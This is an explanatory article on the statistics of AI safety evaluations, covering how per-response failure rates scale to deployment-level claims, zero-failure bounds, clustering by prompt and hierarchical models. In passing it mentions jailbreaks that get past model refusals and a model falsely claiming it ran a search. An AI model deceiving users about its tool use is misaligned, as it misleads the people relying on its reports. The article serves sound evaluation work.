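# From Per-Response Failure Rates to Safety Claims about AI Deployments

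## The units of measurement, from a single response to a deployment

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how often the model's output breaks some rule of safe behaviour. Evaluators collect the model's responses to a set of inputs. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe, and the evaluators report the share that failed. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, or standardised tests, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 68% look only at isolated exchanges of one message and one reply, and that 79% use a pass-fail rate as their main or only result.

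People who rely on evaluation results, such as a developer close to a release or a regulator reviewing one, usually want to know how many conversations will go wrong, how many people that will affect, or whether a serious failure will happen at all. The answers are claims about a deployment, meaning all use of a model in a stated product over a stated period. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Besides this difference in scale, there is a difference in units, because a failure rate for responses can't be converted into one for conversations or people without further assumptions.

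### An invented chatbot

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, each user receives 25 responses a week, sessions have 10 turns, and 1 response in 10,000 is unsafe. These round numbers are fairly realistic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. The chatbot's failure rate equals 10 failures per 100,000 turns. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns for one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4 in real use.

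The chatbot's activity divides into units of several sizes, most of which fit inside one another:

| Unit | What it is | The chatbot in one week |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One model output to one input | 25 million |
| Query | The whole input behind a response, including any earlier conversation | At most 25 million different ones |
| Turn | One user message and the response to it, at its place in a session | 25 million |
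| Session | One conversation, or one agent run (a task that the model works through in steps) | 2.5 million |
| User-week | One user's activity over one week | 1 million |
| Deployment | All use of the model in the product over the stated period | 1 |

### Queries and responses

The distinction between a query and a response matters because the same query can produce different responses. Chatterji and colleagues describe a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over all possible next words. A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends the word to the text and repeats until the response is complete. Each query therefore has a probability distribution over whole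 responses, some of which may be unsafe.

A query's risk is the probability that a single response to it is unsafe. Jones and colleagues call this the "elicitation probability" and estimate it by sampling many responses to the same query and counting the unsafe ones. They found many queries with a risk above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks (inputs written to get around a model's refusals) that the model usually refused. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a similar experiment, with 100 samples for each combination of prompt and settings. Some failures occurred at every setting, including low temperatures, but they were more frequent at higher temperatures, which give unlikely words a better chance of being chosen. One safe response is therefore weak evidence that a query is safe.

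A response-level failure rate is the average of the query risks, weighted by how often each query occurs. Evaluators can only estimate that average from a sample. Suppose they collected 100,000 independent responses from the chatbot and found 10 unsafe ones. The estimate would be 1 in 10,000, but another sample of the same size could easily have contained 6 or 15 unsafe responses. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would cover the true rate 95% of the time. Here it runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000, or from 1,200 to 4,600 unsafe responses a week. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically report the single estimate without an interval, and they recommend calling such figures "observed frequency" rather than "probability". To keep the arithmetic simple, calculations from here on use 1 in 10,000 as the chatbot's true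 rate.

### Sessions, users and the edge of a deployment

A session needs its own definition of failure. Usually, it counts as unsafe if any response in it is unsafe. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of three-turn conversations in which the user declares an intent to self-treat, applies this rule and also reports the unsafe rate at each turn. Its main measure covers only conversations where the first response was safe, and is the share of those in which a later response was unsafe. These failure rates all describe the same model on the same conversations, but they differ because their denominators differ, so a percentage is nearly meaningless unless its denominator is stated.

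Counting people instead of messages also changes the rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages, but 0.07% of users active in a given week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of weekly users. These figures describe users' apparent condition, not failures by the model. The share of users is seven times the share of messages in the first case and five times in the second, so no fixed factor converts a rate per message into a rate per user.

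How evaluators draw a sample also determines whose experience the average reflects. Chatterji and colleagues built one sample that weights users in proportion to the number of messages they send, and another that includes at most six messages from each user. Heavy users dominate the first sample but have little extra weight in the second. If a model fails more often with heavy users, the two samples will give different failure rates, each correct for its own unit of measurement.

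A deployment also has to be defined by the traffic it includes and the period it covers. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They excluded business accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the model, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so they describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic. The period matters as much, because the invented chatbot produces 25 million responses in a week and 1.3 billion in a year.

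### Four things a deployment-level claim can mean

"The chatbot is safe in deployment" could refer to at least four quantities.

The most familiar measure is the expected number of failures, the average count over many comparable periods. For the chatbot, multiplying the number of responses by the failure rate gives 2,500 unsafe responses a week. This measure is right for harms that are individually small and add up. For example, Williams and colleagues track deception about tool use, such as a model falsely stating that it ran a search. One such deception may do a user very little harm, and halving the number of them does about twice as much good as cutting it by a quarter. The count depends, however, on what evaluators choose to call a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applied several definitions to the same 9,000 responses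 per model, and even the ratios between models' failure rates changed with the definition.

The count of failures is a poor guide to the harm from a leaked recipe. Jones and colleagues give the example of instructions for making chlorine gas. Once one user has a working answer, much of the damage is possible, and a second leak adds less than the first. The relevant measure is the probability of at least one failure in the period, which they call aggregate risk. At the chatbot's rate of 1 in 10,000, that probability is practically 1 in any given week. If the rate were only 1 in 100 million responses, the expected number of leaks would be 0.25 a week, and the probability of at least one would be about 22%, assuming failures are independent. Over a year, the expected number would be 13 and a leak would be all but certain, so a claim about aggregate risk has no definite meaning unless it states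 the period.

Neither quantity shows how many people a problem reaches. The chatbot's 2,500 weekly failures could fall on 2,500 different users (0.25% of the total) or on 100 users (0.01%) who each receive nothing but unsafe responses. They could affect anywhere from 250 to 2,500 sessions, or 0.01% to 0.1% of all sessions. The response-level rate is the same in all these cases, so evaluators have to measure or model the share of sessions or users affected.

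The share of users who receive at least one unsafe response is a suitable measure when harm to one person builds slowly and no single response looks very bad. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) examined long test dialogues about mental health and sorted the model's breaches by type. About half were over-confident reassurances, and another 12.1% encouraged dependence on the relationship with the chatbot. One over-confident reassurance is probably harmless to most people, so a hundred spread over a hundred users may do little harm, but a hundred given to the same anxious user over some weeks could do more. For this kind of harm, the share of users who receive five or ten unsafe responses may be more informative than the share who receive at least one.

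The remaining quantity is worst-query risk, the highest risk among all the queries that users send. It needs separate treatment because two versions of the chatbot can have the same response-level rate and expected number of failures but different worst-query risks. For example, every query might have a risk of 1 in 10,000 in the first version, while in the second, 1 query in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never fail. An attacker who finds a bad query in the second version can reuse it at will and publish it. Jones and colleagues treat worst-query risk as a stand-in for the most effective jailbreak that a deployment will meet. They also define behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. It is zero in the first version at any threshold above 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 10,000 in the second.

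### What it takes to move up a level

Epidemiologists have names for the errors they can make when their data describe people but their questions are about populations, or the reverse. *A glossary for multilevel analysis* (Diez Roux, 2002) defines the ecological fallacy as inferring something about individuals from results on groups, and the atomistic fallacy as inferring something about groups from results on their members. A claim about sessions or users that rests only on single responses risks the atomistic fallacy, and inferring the claim from the data requires four assumptions.

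Two failures are independent if one happening leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Turns in a session share a history, so it is doubtful that their failures are independent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but respond less safely many messages later. Evaluators who cannot assume independence need a model of dependence, which is an explicit account of how strongly failures cluster within queries, sessions and users. They don't need this model for the expected number of failures, which is the easiest of the four quantities to defend because averages add up however the failures cluster.

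All four need test inputs that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Developers can get closer to this by using data from a beta test, though use may still change over time. Many safety tests instead select for difficulty. OpenAI's model complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of cases on a set of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such sets are not representative of average traffic. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk. This is sensible when a benchmark covers too little, but not as a general rule, because a test made of hard cases can easily overstate the average failure rate.

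The conditions also have to match: the temperature, the tools available to the model, the developer's standing instructions and the length of the conversation so far. Williams and colleagues come closer to real conditions than most evaluators by taking recorded conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next response. They still call this a single-turn approximation because it may not reproduce the state of external tools or the way user and model adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, they saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. This is some reassurance about a rate per turn, but much less about a rate per session, which also depends on how failures cluster.

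Finally, a measured failure rate depends on whether responses are labeled correctly. Williams and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and they describe their reported rates as the output of a validated but possibly imperfect measurement procedure. Human experts are imperfect graders too. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If a chatbot gives one unsafe response in 10,000, a grader that wrongly flags more than about one in 10,000 safe responses will produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

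## Scaling a failure rate up to deployment volume

The invented chatbot gives 25 million responses a week and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, so its expected number of failures is 2,500 a week. Calculating this number requires much weaker assumptions than calculating the chance of at least one failure.

### The expected number of failures

Let n be the number of responses in the period and p the failure rate. If an unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one scores 0, a response with probability p of being unsafe has an expected score of p. The number of failures is the sum of the n scores, and the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values, so the expected number of failures is n × p.

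This derivation doesn't require failures to be independent. Suppose a fault makes every response unsafe in one week out of 10,000, and the chatbot produces no unsafe responses in any other week. The average is still 2,500 failures a week, although no single week has 2,500. The responses don't need to have equal risks either, because p can be their average risk.

In February 2026, Keita Broadwater used this multiplication to compare models in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The method borrows from reliability engineering, where engineers run components under heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and sampled 100 responses to each at temperature zero, which makes 9,000 responses per model. A language model labeled the responses, and Broadwater multiplied the average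 failure rate by a volume of 100,000 queries. For two of the models, the projected numbers of failures were:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Medium: also any reply to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Broad: also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma often hedged or deflected where the rules called for a refusal, while about 6% of GPT-OSS's responses were incoherent. Counting those incoherent responses as failures more than quadruples GPT-OSS's projected total, though most of them are useless to someone who wants to do harm. On a conventional test with three samples per prompt, the two models had nearly the same safety score (0.978 and 0.989). Raising the temperature from zero to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS's failure rate under the Broad definition from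 about 8% to about 3%, which would cut its projected total by more than half.

Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial and lists this among the projection's assumptions. The projected count doesn't depend on independence, but any margin of error around it does, and Broadwater warns that correlated responses would make such margins too narrow. Evaluators also learn less from a hundred responses to one prompt than from responses to a hundred different prompts, and the next section explains how to correct for this.

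The larger problem is that the projection applies only to 100,000 queries like the 90 in the test. Gemma's Strict rate would mean 1.3 million harmful responses a week if all of the chatbot's traffic resembled those queries, but about 1,300 if only 1 message in 1,000 did and the rest never led to a failure.

### The chance of at least one failure

If responses fail independently, the probability that all n are safe is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli derive this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for control programs that process 10 to 100 inputs a second, where a single wrong output counts as a failure of the whole system. When p is small and n is large, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so the chance of at least one failure depends almost entirely on np,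 the expected number of failures.

Without independence, the same failure rate is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. For a rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Responses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one, if independent | Possible range under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% to 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01% to 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.01% to 100% |
| 25 million | 2,500 | Practically 100% | 0.01% to 100% |

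The bottom of the range occurs when all responses fail together or not at all, and the top occurs when failures are spread out as evenly as possible.

Real deployments are unlikely to reach either extreme, but even moderate clustering makes a large difference. In the previous section's leaked recipe example, an expected count of 0.25 leaks a week meant a 22% chance of at least one leak under independence. If leaks instead come in bursts of 100, perhaps because a jailbreak spreads on a forum, the expected number of bursts is 0.0025 a week and the chance of any leak is about 0.25%. The expected count is still 0.25 leaks a week because each burst brings 100. For a given average rate, the independence formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure when failures cluster, and it doesn't measure how many failures a bad week would bring.

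### What zero observed failures shows

Developers sometimes report that a test found no failures at all. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. If the true rate were 1%, 3,000 independent tests would practically never come out clean. If it were 0.1%, they would come out clean about 5% of the time. The usual upper 95% bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

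p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound for zero failures. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, provided n is above 30. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact formula to false alarms in detecting AI-written text, and finds that a bound below 0.1% requires at least 2,995 tests with no false alarms.

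Zero failures in 3,000 tests therefore leave a failure rate of 0.1% possible, which for the chatbot would mean 25,000 failures a week. The chatbot's true rate is a tenth of that, or 2,500 failures a week, and at that rate it would pass a 3,000-response test without a failure 74% of the time.

To show that the expected count is below one a week, evaluators would need to lower the bound to 1 in 25 million. That takes about 75 million failure-free independent tests, or three weeks' worth of the chatbot's traffic. For any deployment, bounding the expected count at one failure per period takes about three periods' worth of failure-free tests. An expected count of one still means a 63% chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent. Bringing that chance below 5% a week would take about 1.5 billion failure-free tests. A single failure in testing also raises the requirement, because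 the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

These bounds hold only if the tests are independent and evaluators decide in advance how many to run. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* points out that evaluators who keep testing until the results look good need a different method. It is especially easy to read too much into small samples. After three safe responses to a prompt, the query risk could still be as high as 63%, and after 100 it could still be about 3%. In Broadwater's experiment, every model had fewer failure-free prompts after repeated sampling than after three samples per prompt.

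Evaluators must also decide in advance which failure they are counting. Suppose a model has 100 different failure modes, each affecting 1 response in 10,000. In 3,000 tests, evaluators would see about 26 of these modes and miss about 74. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.1% for any one mode chosen beforehand, but the missed modes would together affect 0.74% of responses. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies an upper bound for this combined rate that stays valid whenever evaluators stop testing. It tests the bound in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each using 3,000 sessions drawn from 4,961 recorded ones. Because the failure modes in the whole collection are known, the bound can be compared with the true rate of unseen failures.

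An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. A test with no failures can't establish a lower limit above zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so 25,000 failures a week is only the top of a range that starts at zero. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a case in which using the supposedly cautious bound in a further calculation made an illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results in the same screening programme. Taking the rule of three's bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Their own estimate of that rate, which also drew on expert opinion, gave a probability of 5.3%.

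### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. A frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target isn't extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure is one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

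Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the removal of one bug to 0.08% after six. From a fitted trend line, they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the aviation target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can rule this out. The same applies when a developer retrains a chatbot after a failure, since clean tests of the old version are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

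Another idea was to build a reliable system out of less reliable parts. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote every second. If the versions fail independently, the probability of a system failure within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. A developer who multiplies a chatbot's failure rate by the miss rate of a safety filter also assumes independence, which is just as hard to test when joint failures are very rare.

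### Combining tests with prior evidence

Before testing a new model, developers know how earlier models behaved and how they trained the new one. Bayesian statistics lets analysts use this knowledge. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that describes their beliefs before the test, and update it with the results.

Winkler and colleagues show how much this can help. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. But if doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%, the updated 95% limit is only 0.11%. This limit depends heavily on the prior, however. Even among priors meant to express ignorance, it ranges from almost zero to 1.8% in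 this example.

For the chatbot, suppose experience with an earlier version justifies a prior worth 10,000 responses with one failure. Before any test of the new version, this prior implies 2,500 expected failures a week, with a 95% limit of about 7,500. After 3,000 clean tests, the expected number falls to about 1,900 and the limit to about 5,800. This limit is much lower than the rule of three's 25,000, mostly because of the prior.

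Littlewood and Strigini make this their main objection. They argue that an analyst who starts with no view of the failure rate should, after a failure-free run of any length, give the system even odds of running that long again without failing. By their formula, 3,000 clean tests would give the chatbot about a 1 in 8,300 chance of a failure-free week, and 75 million would give it a 75% chance. They concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also ask what an analyst must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of clean testing, that a system has even odds of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the analyst must already give it a 46% chance of surviving that long, so the test raises the estimate by only four percentage points.

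A strong prior therefore needs strong evidence of its own, which is hard to find for software. Littlewood and Strigini note that software products have no accepted measure of similarity, so it is unclear how much one product's record should count for the next. Even if the products are comparable, a short record of five successes out of five still leaves a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth product will miss its target, under their formula for an analyst who starts with no view. Expert analysis is not a safe replacement for a record either. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong.

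None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that their earlier paper proposed a numerical limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford, and faster computers had already made far more testing possible. Language models are cheap to test compared with aircraft. At the prices in Broadwater's cost illustration, where about 11,000 graded responses cost $0.95, 75 million would cost around $6,300. Large models and long conversations would cost much more to test, but a company that serves 25 million responses a week could probably still afford it.

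Littlewood and Strigini argue that as tests become cheaper, doubt shifts to whether the test set-up and the method for judging outputs can be trusted. In 75 million tests, even one false alarm per million safe responses would leave the chatbot's evaluators about 75 alarms to check. A grader that missed real failures would be worse, because the test would show no failures and nobody would have a reason to look further.

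## Uncertainty when responses are grouped by prompt

Broadwater's 9,000 responses per model came from 90 prompts, each sampled 100 times. A prompt that leads to an unsafe response once will probably do so again, so a margin of error that assumes the responses are independent is too narrow. The more alike the responses to each prompt are, the more the margin understates the uncertainty.

### The design effect

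Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the correlation between the scores (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe) of two responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts have the same query risk, and 1 if each prompt's responses are either all unsafe or all safe. In general, ρ is the variance of the query risks divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate.

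Suppose evaluators draw k prompts at random and take m responses to each. A single score has a variance of p(1 − p). The number of failures for one prompt is the sum of m scores, and its variance is the sum of the m variances plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of responses. This adds up to

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the responses were independent, the variance would be only m × p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Because the prompts are independent of each other, the same factor applies to the variance of the failure rate estimated from all k prompts.

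With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The effective sample size is 9,000 / 50.5, or about 178, which means the estimate is about as precise as one from 178 independent responses. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate, grows by a factor of √50.5, or about 7. Gemma's failure rate under Broadwater's Strict definition was 5.36%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.9% to 5.8% if the responses were independent, but it runs from about 2% to 9% with ρ = 0.5.

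The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but high correlations do occur. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time, which implies a high ρ. The paper describes this pattern as common in agent evaluations.

### More samples or more prompts

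Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts. For k prompts with m responses each,

variance = (variance between prompts + variance within a prompt ÷ m) ÷ k.

The variance between prompts comes from the choice of prompts, because another draw would have included easier or harder ones. The variance within a prompt comes from sampling. Taking more responses per prompt reduces only the variance within prompts, while adding prompts reduces both. For 90 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the gains from resampling run out quickly:

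| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 270 | 135 |
| 10 | 900 | 164 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 178 |
| No limit | No limit | 180 |

By contrast, 900 prompts with one response each would count as 900 independent responses. Miller gives a similar example in which the prompts' average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Using two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half, but no number of responses per prompt can cut it by more than two thirds.

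Setting the temperature to zero, as Broadwater did in the main test, doesn't avoid the problem. In Miller's example, each prompt then always gives the result that was more likely before. The variance within prompts disappears, but the variance between prompts triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per prompt, the total variance is the same as before, and resampling can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise.

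The relevant part of the variance depends on the claim. If a developer wants to know whether a new version fails less often on the same 90 prompts, only the variance within prompts matters because the prompts are fixed, and 9,000 responses are plenty. A claim about a deployment concerns prompts that nobody has tested, so the variance between prompts matters too, and it usually contributes most of the uncertainty once there are several responses per prompt. Miller's formulas cover this case by treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. But benchmark authors usually write or select their prompts, so this population is closer to the prompts they might have written or selected than to real traffic.

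With a budget of 9,000 responses, evaluators who want the average failure rate should ideally use 9,000 prompts, with one response each. But a new prompt may cost more than another response, since somebody has to write and check it. If it costs c times as much, the variance for a given budget is lowest at m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) responses per prompt. For c = 100 and ρ = 0.5, m is 10. Sampling more responses per prompt than this mainly helps to find individual prompts with a low but real risk, which matters for the rarest failures.

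### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance, but they can correct for grouping without estimating it. For language model evaluations, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Evaluators subtract the overall failure rate from every score, add up these differences within each prompt, square each prompt's total, and add up the squares. They then divide this sum by the square of the total number of responses and take the square root to get the standard error.

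Suppose 9 of the 90 prompts produce a failure in all 100 responses and the other 81 never do, so the failure rate is 10%. If a failure counts as 1 and any other response as 0, the differences from the 10% average add up to 90 for each failing prompt and −10 for each of the others. The squares of these totals add up to 9 × 8,100 + 81 × 100 = 81,000. Dividing by the square of the number of responses, 9,000², gives 0.001, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval should therefore run from about 4% to 16%. The formula for independent responses gives a standard error of 0.32 points, which is ten times too small, and an interval from 9.4% to 10.6%.

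Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in many languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The two reading tests differ so much that it would be unwise to assume a standard correction without looking at the data.

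The method also works for other groupings. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour et al., 2025) uses a version of it with users as the clusters.

### Why normal approximations fail with few data points

Evaluators usually calculate a 95% interval as the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested how well this works for small evaluations by simulating 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

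Rare failures make this much worse. If the true failure rate is 1%, a sample of 100 independent responses contains no failures 37% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero and the interval is just the point 0%, so it can contain the true rate at most 63% of the time. Clustered standard errors are also zero when there are no failures. A large number of responses is therefore not enough for a reliable interval if there are only a few failures, or if they come from only a few prompts.

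For independent responses, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximate method designed for pass-fail data, or a simple Bayesian interval. They generally prefer both to the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be too wide. For grouped responses, intervals from both the ordinary and clustered formulas contained the true score too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured this model, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model with the same priors. In further simulations where the priors didn't match the data, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

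If a test finds no failures, evaluators can get a valid bound without modelling how the responses are grouped. Suppose all 9,000 responses to the 90 prompts were safe. The rule of three gives an upper 95% bound of 0.033%, but this is valid only if the responses are independent. For a given average failure rate, a test is most likely to find no failures when each prompt either always fails or never fails. Repeated responses to a prompt then add no information, so the test is equivalent to 90 independent trials, for which the exact bound is 3.3%. This bound holds for any value of ρ, provided that the prompts are a random sample. It is about 100 times as high as the rule-of-three bound, and for the invented chatbot it would allow about 800,000 failures a week.

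### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

The usual model for repeated responses to several prompts is the beta-binomial model. It draws each prompt's risk from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The m responses to a prompt then fail independently, each with that prompt's risk, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Bowyer and colleagues describe the beta distribution by its average p and a concentration d. If d is large, all prompts have risks near p, and if d is small, most have risks near 0 or 1. The correlation ρ equals 1/(d + 1), so d = 1 gives the earlier value of 0.5.

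To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of pairs of p and d from their priors and calculate how probable the observed failures would be under each pair. They then resample the pairs in proportion to those probabilities. The middle 95% of the resampled values of p form a credible interval, which contains the true failure rate with 95% probability if the model and priors are right.

The same model improves the estimates for individual prompts. After s failures in m responses, a prompt's expected risk is (dp + s)/(d + m). Suppose the average failure rate is 10% and one prompt has failed three times out of three. If ρ is 0.5, its expected risk is 78%. If ρ is 0.05, its expected risk is 22%, because prompts then differ so little that three failures are more likely to be bad luck. After 100 failures out of 100, the expected risk is 86% even with ρ = 0.05. This method, called partial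 pooling, moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it furthest where there is little data.

Hierarchical models extend this grouping to more levels. HiBayES, a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, groups repeated responses by item, items by subdomain, subdomains by domain, and domains by language model. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for expensive evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points. They use a beta-binomial version for the GAIA results because an ordinary binomial model fits poorly when most tasks have success rates of 0% or 100%.

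Their first example also shows that a hierarchical model can change the estimate as well as its margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding items correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average over all items is about 78%, while the HiBayES estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domains. The results differ because the plain average gives every item equal weight and the model gives every domain equal weight. Luettgau and colleagues treat the plain average as an overestimate, but it measures a different quantity. Either figure would describe a deployment only if the deployment's traffic happened to have the same weights.

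### Different prompts that are nearly the same

All these methods treat the prompts themselves as independent, which is doubtful if some are reworded versions of others. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) looks for such overlap with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Its method groups prompts with similar embeddings and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same risk. It infers the number of groups from the data and averages over the groups with equal weight.

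One test of the method used four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool, with 25 responses to each prompt from two small language models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Accounting for the groups reduced the average error in predicting results for held-out prompts by 4% to 73%.

The estimated rates also changed. On one set of attacks, the plain averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, which makes Pythia look clearly more robust, but the grouped estimates were 26% and 24%. When people labeled the groups instead, the order reversed, with 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia. Weighting groups equally makes sense if near-duplicate prompts are an accident of how the benchmark was built, but less so if attackers use many variants of one attack.

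For Mamba on the same attacks, the plain interval was 22% to 40%, but this method's grouped interval was 24% to 28%, even though the correction lowers the effective number of prompts. The grouped interval is narrower because the method averages over the groups in the benchmark and does not treat them as a sample from a wider range of attacks. It therefore leaves out uncertainty about kinds of attack that the benchmark doesn't contain.

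### When to stop sampling

Because repeated samples have diminishing returns, evaluators can save money by stopping early. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding samples until the credible intervals reach a width set in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool that does this for grouped data, which the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026. Optstop recalculates the intervals as results arrive. It stops sampling an item once that item's interval is narrow enough, and it stops sampling a whole group of items, such as one model's results on one task, once the interval for the group's average is narrower than a threshold (5 percentage points by default). It can also stop when the interval has practically stopped shrinking.

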